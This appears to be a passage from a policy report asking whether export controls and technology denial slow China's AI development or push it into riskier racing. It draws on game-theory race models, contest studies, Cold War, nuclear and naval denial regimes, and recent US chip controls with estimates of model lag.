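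In this model, only the more capable AI can cause a disaster, so the laggard's haste does no harm while it is behind. Whether pacing is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the average danger of racing, called the effective hazard, is below 0.5, joint restraint between companies that start level does not last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable.

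This model is a poor fit for a maintained gap because the leader in the model slows down and lets its rival catch up, whereas the coalition wants to slow down and stay ahead. The model also leaves out the possibility that a laggard with a weaker system causes a disaster through carelessness, which is the main worry in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a company can hide a new model for six months while its rival develops at half speed. If it races during that time, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. They suggest that outside evaluators could reduce the temptation to race by reporting on internal models. An excluded state would have reason to want the same assurance from the coalition.

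### Models with identical players

Some models cannot show how a gap affects the laggard because their players are identical. In one such model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence early. A catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it, so waiting does not protect a player from its rival's mistakes. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect when the players deploy, so even an enormous risk does not stop the race.

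The argument depends on the players being alike. Suppose the leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the laggard's has a 30% chance. If the laggard deploys first, it replaces the smaller risk with the larger one, so the risk no longer cancels out of the comparison. Tan also mentions a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Because its players are identical, that model also cannot show whether a gap helps.

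Even in models with a leader and a laggard, the two are usually identical in other ways. Stafford and colleagues give both states the same enmity, Roussel and colleagues give them the same view of catastrophe, and Fudenberg and Koh have both companies earn profits the same way. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of being behind. But an excluded state may also have fewer safety researchers, care more about catching up, or worry less about losing control, and any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the gap.

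### People who are behind in contests

Research on contests offers some evidence about how people behave when they are losing. *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which two rivals choose how variable their progress is, but not its average speed.

Suppose a player is 10 points behind with one round left. If the difference between the two players' scores in that round has a standard deviation of 5 points, the player behind has roughly a 2% chance of winning. A riskier strategy that raises the standard deviation to 20 would increase that chance to 31%. The same strategy would reduce the leader's chance from 98% to 69%. Anderson and Cabral proved that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. They also gave a condition under which both players gamble while the contest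 is close.

Taking risks carries no penalty in their model, so a laggard never gives up. A player 60 points behind would still choose the wild strategy, although it would win only about 0.1% of the time. If that strategy also had a small chance of ruining both players, it would hardly be worth trying from 60 points behind but might still be worth trying from 10. This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' finding that the dangerous laggard is behind the leader, but not hopelessly so.

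Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka tested a simple version of this question in the laboratory in *Risk-Taking Tournaments* (2010). Pairs of participants competed for a prize, and one could start with a lead. Both chose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. Nieken and Sliwka also varied how closely the results of the two players' risky strategies were correlated.

That link matters because a leader can sometimes protect its lead by copying the laggard. Suppose again that the laggard is 10 points behind, that each risky strategy has a standard deviation of 20, and that safe ones add nothing. If only the laggard gambles, it wins 31% of the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, it wins 36% of the time, so the leader should play safe. If their results always match, the laggard cannot win when both gamble, so the leader should copy it. In this example, copying improves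 the leader's chances whenever the correlation between the two results is above one half.

Nieken and Sliwka found that participants in their experiment mostly behaved as the theory predicted. American and Chinese AI companies use similar methods, so if one side cut its testing to move faster, the other might do the same to protect its position. But the participants in the experiment competed for modest sums of money, and a failed gamble harmed nobody else.

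In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero used results from international weightlifting to study professionals with much more at stake. A weightlifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each counts. Athletes announce the weight before every attempt, so researchers can observe how much risk they meant to take as well as the result, whereas in most competitions they can observe only the result.

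Weightlifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those at the top or far down the ranking took smaller ones. Those near the top also failed more often than their ability would suggest, even though they had the most to gain. This is the best evidence here that competitors close behind gamble while those far behind give up. The comparison with states is limited, however, because a weightlifter who fails mainly harms himself, and he competes against many others under rules that everyone accepts.

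Investment funds are a slightly closer comparison, because their managers take risks with other people's money. Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996 that American funds doing badly by the middle of the year tended to increase their risk in the second half. Jeffrey Busse re-examined the question in 2001 using daily instead of monthly returns and found no such pattern. The result therefore depended on how the researchers measured risk, even in a field with plentiful data.

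None of these studies includes a disaster that would ruin both sides, or decision-makers who answer to a whole country. Within a state, ministries, companies and generals may also disagree about whether the race is lost. The weightlifting result makes it plausible that a wide enough gap discourages a rival, but it cannot show whether a gap of 12 or 24 months would be wide enough.

### What would show whether China is gambling

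An experiment could provide some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. Researchers could give pairs of participants different starting positions and let them trade safety for speed, at the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both players' earnings. They could then vary the size of the gap, whether participants could see it and whether the laggard expected it to close. If risk-taking fell steadily as the gap grew, that would support the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If it rose and then fell, mainly among participants who lost heavily when their rival won, that would support *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Teams of former officials would be better participants than students, though fewer would be available.

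Researchers could use the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad to test this question on real companies. The rule should hurt Chinese developers that train in foreign data centres more than those that already use Huawei's chips at home. Researchers could compare how long each group tests its models before release, which dangerous abilities it tests for and how often it delays a launch over the results. If the developers that lost the most compute also cut their testing the most, denial would be making them gamble. If they trained fewer models but tested each one as thoroughly as before, the gap would be slowing them without making their work more dangerous. The comparison would need records from before the rule took effect, because companies that rent abroad may have been more or less careful to begin with.

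It would be harder to learn how bad the Chinese leadership thinks coming second would be. Decisions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence than public speeches. If the Chinese government held back a leading model on safety grounds while American companies were moving ahead, it would be treating a disaster as much worse than losing, and a state that holds that view has little reason to gamble when it is behind.

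## Whether denied states slow down or push harder

Governments withheld technology from one another long before AI, so there is a record of how excluded states responded. A country that cannot buy a jet engine may want one more than before, get one ten years late, and build missiles in the meantime. These effects can occur together, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Supporters of denial cite the delay, while critics cite the resentment or the missiles. In AI, delay affects how long a capability gap lasts, and a stronger wish to catch up affects how hard the excluded state races. If that state switches to a different technology, the coalition can end up guarding one that its rival no longer needs.

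### CoCom and Soviet computers

A denial regime is a standing arrangement among suppliers to withhold a technology from named states. The best-known example, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), ran from 1950 to 1994. The United States and its allies used it to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal organisation for coordinating national controls. Its members regularly approved exceptions, including for computers.

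Soviet engineers could design good computers, but Soviet factories struggled to mass-produce them. *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello's thesis on Western controls and Soviet computing, describes a 1967 decision to import foreign computers and use them to jump-start domestic production. Soviet and East European engineers then copied IBM's System/360, which had been announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in 1972. If a given sum bought twice as much computing every two years, an eight-year lag meant getting a sixteenth as much for the same money.

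Western machines were already far better in 1967. CoCom was 17 years old by then and may have contributed to that gap. The decision to copy also kept the Soviet Union behind, since it could copy a machine only after IBM had built it. Cappiello concludes that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. In an article on a blocked $13 million computer sale, Time reported that Western experts put the Soviet lag at three to ten years, depending on the type of technology, and did not think it was shrinking.

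How much of the lag CoCom caused is unclear. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American diplomats' professional association (AFSA), quotes the former CIA economist James Noren recalling that the agency was "consistently bearish" about the controls. The United States often failed to win its allies' support, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its bloc. The 1979 congressional study found that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed intelligence on Soviet acquisitions but could not judge what the latest changes to the controls had achieved.

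Some restricted goods reached the Soviet Union despite CoCom. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold it machine tools for shaping quieter submarine propellers. But ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* uses Soviet archives to show that institutions competed for restricted computers in ways that wasted much of the benefit. The Soviet Union would probably have lagged in computing even without CoCom, though by less. The evidence that the restrictions made it want computers more is even weaker, because the Soviet armed forces wanted them before the West refused to sell them.

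### Nuclear suppliers and the routes they closed

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. At about the same time, a scientist working for Pakistan's nuclear programme stole uranium enrichment know-how from a project in the Netherlands (Hibbs, 2021). Shocked governments examined their exports more closely. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had relied on ordinary industrial goods for a secret weapons programme led the group to control many more of them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

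Controls that fail to stop a weapons programme can still slow it down or push it onto a different technical route. *Frustration and Delay*, a 2019 article by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, examines these side effects. In 1976, for example, France agreed to supply Pakistan with a plant that could extract plutonium, but it withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan also had a project to enrich uranium, based on the stolen Dutch designs. Enrichment became the main route, and Pakistan tested uranium bombs in 1998. It also built a plutonium reactor.

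The French withdrawal closed one route to a bomb, but nobody can say how many years it delayed Pakistan, which was already pursuing the alternative. Pakistan's motive also predated the withdrawal. Its leaders had decided in early 1972 to seek a bomb, weeks after losing a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh.

A state that expects to be denied technology may also hurry to buy it. *Preventing Illegal Exports* describes how Iraq set out to buy parts for 50 gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and enough raw materials and parts for a few thousand more. Iraqi officials knew that some parts might be obsolete by the time their programme needed them, but they were more afraid of being unable to get them later. Iraq bought sooner because it expected controls, and it probably wasted money as a result.

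North Korea stopped importing centrifuge parts after 2003, Quartz reported, which is partly why its enrichment plant surprised the United States. Customs officers and spies can estimate a programme's size from the parts it imports, so when a state makes its own, suppliers lose that information as well as their control.

### Kemp's centrifuges

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is the strongest challenge to controls on nuclear technology. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what a state needs to build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge and whether countries had managed it without outside help. He used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

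Kemp concluded that nearly all states could now build centrifuges without foreign assistance or any material that suppliers could control. The technological barrier was real at first but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering tools improved. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) gives his count of 14 countries that developed centrifuges with minimal resources. Documents from the National Security Archive describe an early US effort, in 1960, to persuade West European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. By Kemp's dating, those controls could make a difference for perhaps ten to thirty years.

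Kemp found one or two exceptions, Libya and possibly Iraq, where the state seemed unable to run a research programme well. He thinks technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. His evidence is also about the ability to enrich uranium, which does not always lead to a bomb. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges without going on to build weapons. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek weapons, though he does not propose ending the controls.

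Kemp's argument applies only partly to AI. A bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium, and a centrifuge design from the 1960s will still produce it. An AI company that can build only older chips stays behind as long as the leader keeps improving. But if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a virus, the excluded state needs to reach that level only once, and controls will eventually fail in the way he describes.

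### Programmes that never began

Kemp's history leaves out states that considered a weapons programme and decided against it. The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for them in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He tested whether states that depended on the United States for trade and protection became less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme after Washington made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. He used statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of US sanctions over nuclear weapons, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

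Sanctions failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already running, but the threat of sanctions deterred new ones. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the three decades or so after that, a fall from about one every two years to about one every fifteen.

When the threat of sanctions works, no sanctions are imposed, so the success is easy to miss. Suppose 20 states are considering building a bomb, 15 of them dependent on the United States and five not. Without any threat, 40% of each group would start a programme, or six dependent states and two independent ones. The threat deters the six but not the two. The United States sanctions those two, and neither gives up. A count of imposed sanctions alone would show no successes in two attempts, although the threat prevented six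 of the eight programmes.

The fall in new programmes had other possible causes. Reviewers of Miller's later book, in an International Security Studies Forum roundtable, found the evidence on sanctions convincing but noted that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also spreading in those years. Miller's comparison between dependent and independent states helps isolate the effect of sanctions, since the treaty and the export controls applied to both, but dependent states may also have felt safer under American protection.

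Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that the threat of sanctions could stop even an active nuclear programme if the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. South Korea cancelled its order for a French plutonium plant in 1976 under American pressure. Taiwan also backed down in the 1970s, but it remained interested and resumed secret work in the 1980s, until Washington forced it to stop again in 1988.

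Trade can make such threats stronger. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian nuclear programme gives a state more technical capacity but also makes secret work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. This partly answers Fuhrmann's finding that civilian help encourages weapons programmes. It also suggests that a supplier that cuts a country off completely has less left to threaten it with.

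Ariel Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, found that the most common coercive tactics did more to increase the risk of proliferation than to encourage states to reverse course. The study merged 14 existing datasets into more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. A policy's effect depended most on whether it made the target feel more or less secure. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, adds that researchers who record only success or failure miss cases where a policy makes the target more dangerous than before.

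Both sets of findings can be right. The successes Miller counts are mostly states that never started a programme and so never had sanctions imposed on them, while the states that governments do coerce are more likely to be determined already. This selection effect may also make coercion look more harmful in Petrovics' data than it is. China's AI programme is already running and does not depend on American protection, so it fits the cases Miller counts as failures. A smaller country still deciding whether to build its own frontier models would probably be easier to deter.

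Sanctions also differ from denial because a state can end them by changing its behaviour. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions remain useful only if relief is prompt and worth having. A state has no such reason for restraint if suppliers intend to keep it behind whatever it does.

### India's cryogenic engine

In January 1991, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy rocket stages and the knowledge to build them from Glavkosmos, a Soviet state company. ISRO wanted to launch heavy communications satellites on its own rockets, and it needed a cryogenic engine to do so. This kind of engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more push per kilogram than any fuel ISRO was using. But the hydrogen has to stay at about −253°C, and the pumps have to spin very fast in that cold.

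The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries set up in 1987 to restrict exports of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The engine fell under the rules because a rocket that can launch a satellite can, in principle, carry a warhead. But a cryogenic rocket makes a poor missile, because it takes hours to fuel and the hydrogen keeps boiling away. India's Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used solid fuel in its first stage.

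In May 1992, the United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. Russia had inherited the contract and badly needed American cooperation in space. In July 1993, Russia cancelled the transfer of know-how, and the United States allowed it to launch Western satellites and join the space station project. India still got hardware under a revised deal for seven finished stages.

ISRO began developing its own version in 1994. That November, police in the state of Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic work, for espionage. Federal investigators later found the charges false, but the programme had lost its leader. The Russian stages let ISRO fly its new rocket from April 2001. The first flight with an Indian cryogenic engine, in April 2010, failed when a fuel pump stopped soon after ignition. The second succeeded on 5 January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia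 withdrew its help.

The denial caused only part of that delay, because ISRO would have needed years to master the engine even with Russian teachers. A rough comparison is the Viking engine, which burns fuels that are easier to handle. A French company agreed in 1974 to teach Indian engineers to build it, and the Indian version first flew in 1993. If the Russian transfer had also taken 19 years, the cryogenic engine would have flown in 2010, which means the denial added about four years. If the transfer had taken only ten years, the denial added 13. The French comparison probably understates the delay caused by the denial, because for much of those 19 years ISRO had no rocket ready to use the Viking engine. Narayanan's arrest, which had nothing to do with export controls, may also account for some of the delay.

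ISRO had been studying cryogenic engines in the 1980s, so India's interest in the engine predated the American objection. But the objection led India to develop the engine at home instead of buying it and learning from it, and Indian politicians and engineers came to treat the engine as a matter of national pride. ISRO went on to build a larger one, which first flew in 2017 and later helped send a lander to the Moon.

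India's missile programme continued with solid fuel. India tested the Agni-V, which has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, in April 2012, almost two years before its cryogenic engine worked. The denial therefore delayed a civilian rocket but did not stop the weapons the regime was meant to prevent. India joined the regime in 2016.

*Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) describes a "birth defect" of missile controls, the perception that they serve countries that have the technology against those that do not. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that the controls hardly affected sales by Russia, China and North Korea, although they could slow some programmes or make them more expensive. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, described excluded states trading weapons technology with one another. Salisbury points out that North Korea made great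 progress with missiles despite one of the most extensive embargoes in history.

### Japan and the ratio it signed

The 5:5:3 ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000. Japanese negotiators had asked for 70% of the American figure, because their planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At the 60% they got, the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of Japan's, which was large enough to attack, rather than 1.43 times, which was not.

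In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or Hong Kong, which made an attack on Japan harder. The treaty also saved a great deal of money. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 ships, built or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921, and by the middle of the decade it was spending roughly half as much.

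The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought a building race would leave Japan much further behind the United States. Katō Kanji, an unrelated admiral on the same delegation, thought the ratio was humiliating and dangerous. Their disagreement split the navy for more than a decade. The United States' 1924 ban on Japanese immigration made it easier to present the ratio as another insult.

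The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan got close to 70% overall but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overruled the naval staff and signed, his opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. Over the next two years, the navy forced out many senior officers who had supported the treaties. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936.

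Japan had wanted a large battle fleet before 1922, so the ratio did not create that wish. But the ratio gave opponents of cooperation a simple number to attack, and supporting the treaty became dangerous for Japanese politicians. The occupation of Manchuria in 1931 and the army's growing power, neither of which the ratio caused, also turned Japan against the treaties.

The delay is easier to see, since Japan started no new battleship between the treaty and 1937, when it laid down the giant *Yamato*. In the meantime, it put money into cruisers, submarines, torpedoes and naval aircraft. Some of the small ships it built carried so many weapons that they were unstable, but several of these alternatives served Japan better in the Second World War than its battleships did.

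Katō Tomosaburō had been right about the building race. For most of the treaty's life, the United States did not build all the ships it was entitled to, so Japan's actual strength relative to the US Navy was above 60%. In July 1940, with no treaty in force, Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese nationalists saw the ratio as a limit on Japan, but it had also limited the United States, which had several times Japan's industrial capacity.

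### Germany and the limits it did not choose

The victors of the First World War wrote the Treaty of Versailles without Germany and threatened to resume the war if it refused to sign. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It described these limits as a first step towards general disarmament. The other powers never disarmed to match, and Germany cited this when it left the international disarmament talks in 1933.

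Germany began to evade the limits almost immediately. German firms designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands. The German army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s and tested tanks near Kazan. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and found many violations, but they could not inspect the Soviet sites.

The Treaty of Versailles did not mention rockets. The German army began to study them around 1930 and hired the engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932. His work led to the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which Germany used against London, Antwerp and other cities from September 1944. The V-2 cost so much that Germany would have done better to build more aircraft. Because the treaty left rockets out, they appealed to officers who could not have heavy guns. But the officers also wanted a surprise weapon with a longer range than any gun,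 and they continued the work after Hitler openly abandoned the treaty's limits in March 1935. So the treaty probably encouraged the first experiments but does not explain the V-2.

Hitler also accepted one naval limit willingly. In June 1935 he agreed to keep Germany's surface fleet to 35% of Britain's, a ratio his own government had proposed.

| Limit | How the weaker side accepted it | How long it lasted | What the weaker side did |
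|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, in force from 1920 | The victors dictated it | About 15 years | Cheated from the early 1920s |
| Washington, signed in 1922 | Japan negotiated and won concessions | About 15 years | Mostly complied, then gave two years' notice |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935 | Germany proposed the ratio | Under 4 years | Stayed below the ceiling until it renounced the agreement |

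In these cases, limits that states accepted willingly did not last longer than imposed ones. The Versailles limits lasted about as long as the Washington limits, and the limit Hitler volunteered for was the shortest-lived. Consent seems to have had more effect on how honest states were. Japan exceeded the permitted weight on some cruisers, but its rivals knew roughly how many battleships it had and when it would be free to build more, while Germany's rivals had to guess.

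Like Germany under Versailles, China has every reason to hide how it gets around the coalition's AI controls. A binding limit on the pace of American AI development, of the kind Amodei wants, would also constrain the stronger side, something Japan got and Germany did not.

### Why suppliers refuse some states and not others

Suppliers deny technology to the states they fear, which are often the ones already trying hardest to get it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exists because of India's nuclear test and Pakistan's theft. Comparing the group's targets with other countries would therefore show that denied states want nuclear weapons more, even if denial had no effect on what any country wanted.

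The same problem can exaggerate the delay. Central planning also held back Soviet computing, so a researcher who compared the Soviet Union with Japan, which could buy American technology, would attribute too much of the gap to CoCom. Controls can also look weaker than they are if suppliers apply them mainly to states that are rich or determined enough to get around them.

The best evidence comes from cases in which access changed for reasons unrelated to the excluded state. The case of India's engine comes close. India wanted the engine about as much in 1993 as in 1991, but the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the new Russian government needed American goodwill. We can therefore be fairly confident that the denial caused the change of plan, but not that it caused the full 20 years. The French withdrawal from Pakistan is less useful, because France acted partly on growing evidence of what Pakistan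 intended.

### Years gained and minds changed

The evidence that denial delays states is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they want. Controls seem to have delayed India by several years and probably slowed Soviet computing. Treaty limits held back Japanese battleships and most German weapons for about 15 years. Delays were longest where a technology needed specialised factories and skills, and where the excluded state was badly organised. Determined states eventually got what they wanted, except where they depended on the country pressuring them, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

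Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent the outcome. New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* compares non-proliferation to medicine, which nobody considers a failure just because patients eventually die. The comparison is fair as long as the extra time is used well. The Treaty of Versailles kept Germany weak for 15 years, but France and Britain were still unprepared when it rearmed.

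Pakistan, India, Japan and the Soviet Union all wanted the technologies in question before they were denied them. Denial tended to change who led the pursuit, or how they went about it. In Japan the ratio helped the navy's hardliners defeat their colleagues, and in India denial led customers to develop the technology themselves. Denial could likewise give more influence to Chinese officials who wanted domestic chips before 2022, even if China as a whole wanted advanced AI no more than before.

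Internal budgets would be the best evidence on motivation, because a government that had become more determined would move money from other uses to the denied technology soon after the refusal. Historians could check this in Russian archives for CoCom and in Indian archives for the cryogenic engine, if they could see the spending plans from just before and just after each decision.

The early history of CoCom offers another test. After the Korean War began, its members restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, until Britain and others dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. Researchers could compare China's investment in making the newly available goods with its investment in making goods that stayed under embargo. If spending fell only for the goods it could now import, denial had been driving the effort. Soviet aid to China, which ended abruptly in 1960,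 would complicate the comparison, so it would work best for goods the Soviet Union had never supplied.

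## Whether chip controls have slowed China's AI or hardened the race

The American controls on AI chips are the closest available test of a maintained gap, because they involve the technology and the two states that the argument is about. Over the controls' first four years, the United States pulled far ahead in compute, but China's best models stayed within months of the American ones. Supporters of the controls blame loopholes for the small gap in models, while critics think it proves that denying China chips doesn't work.

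### The controls since October 2022

Washington restricted individual Chinese companies before it restricted the whole country. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from producing them for Huawei, and it kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. The October 2022 rules applied to every Chinese buyer.

| Date | What the US government did | What Chinese companies could still get legally |
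|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and connection speed, and tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Dropped the connection-speed test, which brought in the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's H20, much weaker for training |
| December 2024 | Restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Memory they had stockpiled |
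| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, then allowed sales again in July | The H20, from July |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the stronger H200 | Licensed H200s |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies above a threshold | Rented compute below the threshold |

The controls never completely cut China off. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying r1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Policy also changed direction more than once. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster. The House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by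 May. In November the Commerce Department issued its own rule.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Those figures predate Kimi K3, a model the Beijing startup Moonshot released in July 2026.

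The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results. It places models on a single scale based on their results on many tests, then finds the date when American models reached the same level. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched an American model from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cyber skills, it matched a model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

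The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, the two scored 42% and 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so unpublished tests probably measure the gap better.

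Assessments of Kimi K3 differed in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own published results.

A week after the release, government testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

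The percentage gap between Chinese and American models can narrow without China catching up, because scores bunch together when the leading models are close to the maximum on a test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) still reported that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months.

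These measurements show no clear trend, but they show that four years of controls have not yet produced a lasting lead of a year or more.

### Why compute diverged and performance did not

Anthropic cites a projection that puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could still grow under this projection, since the figure would fall to 2% if Huawei doubled its output in 2027 and Nvidia quadrupled its own. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened access further.

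A large difference in compute can correspond to a fairly short delay because the frontier moves so fast. If bigger training runs and better methods together multiply the leaders' effective compute by ten each year, a company with 3.5 times less than the leader is about 6.5 months behind. That ratio is Parrack's estimate of the gap between leading American and Chinese companies. A company with nine times less is 11.5 months behind, and each further doubling of the ratio adds only 3.6 months.

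Tenfold growth is only an illustrative assumption. With fivefold growth, a 3.5-fold disadvantage would mean a delay of about nine months. At either rate, the controls have to cut a Chinese company's compute by a large factor to add a year to its lag.

Chips also last for years, so the H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally kept working after Washington restricted them. And, as Heim argued, China can keep up in training while running short of compute for everything else, so the gap in what the two countries can do with their models is wider than the gap between the models themselves.

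### Smuggled chips

Smuggling adds directly to China's stock of compute, though outsiders know little about how much. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

American prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, those servers would contain roughly 67,000 chips. Anthropic also cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China.

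Under the tenfold assumption, a developer that doubled its compute with smuggled chips would cut its lag by about 3.6 months. The benefit would be smaller if the chips arrived in scattered batches, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together.

### Rented chips

Renting computing power abroad solves that problem, because a foreign data centre can legally install a complete cluster with the maker's support. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3, the most celebrated Chinese model of 2026, is weak evidence that China can do without American hardware.

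The November rule targets this route. It adds up the compute of linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work between sites. But the threshold of about 750 H100s still allows useful work. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months, though newer models need much more.

*路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) collects press reports of the first reactions. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia and rented more compute in Europe, and it is considering Chinese chips for training. Nvidia has asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

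The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a rental price of $7.19 an hour for one model of Blackwell chip in late November, 7% less than at the end of October. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, roughly seven times the threshold. The fall fits a sudden loss of Chinese customers, but a one-month change could have other explanations.

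People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access abroad. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

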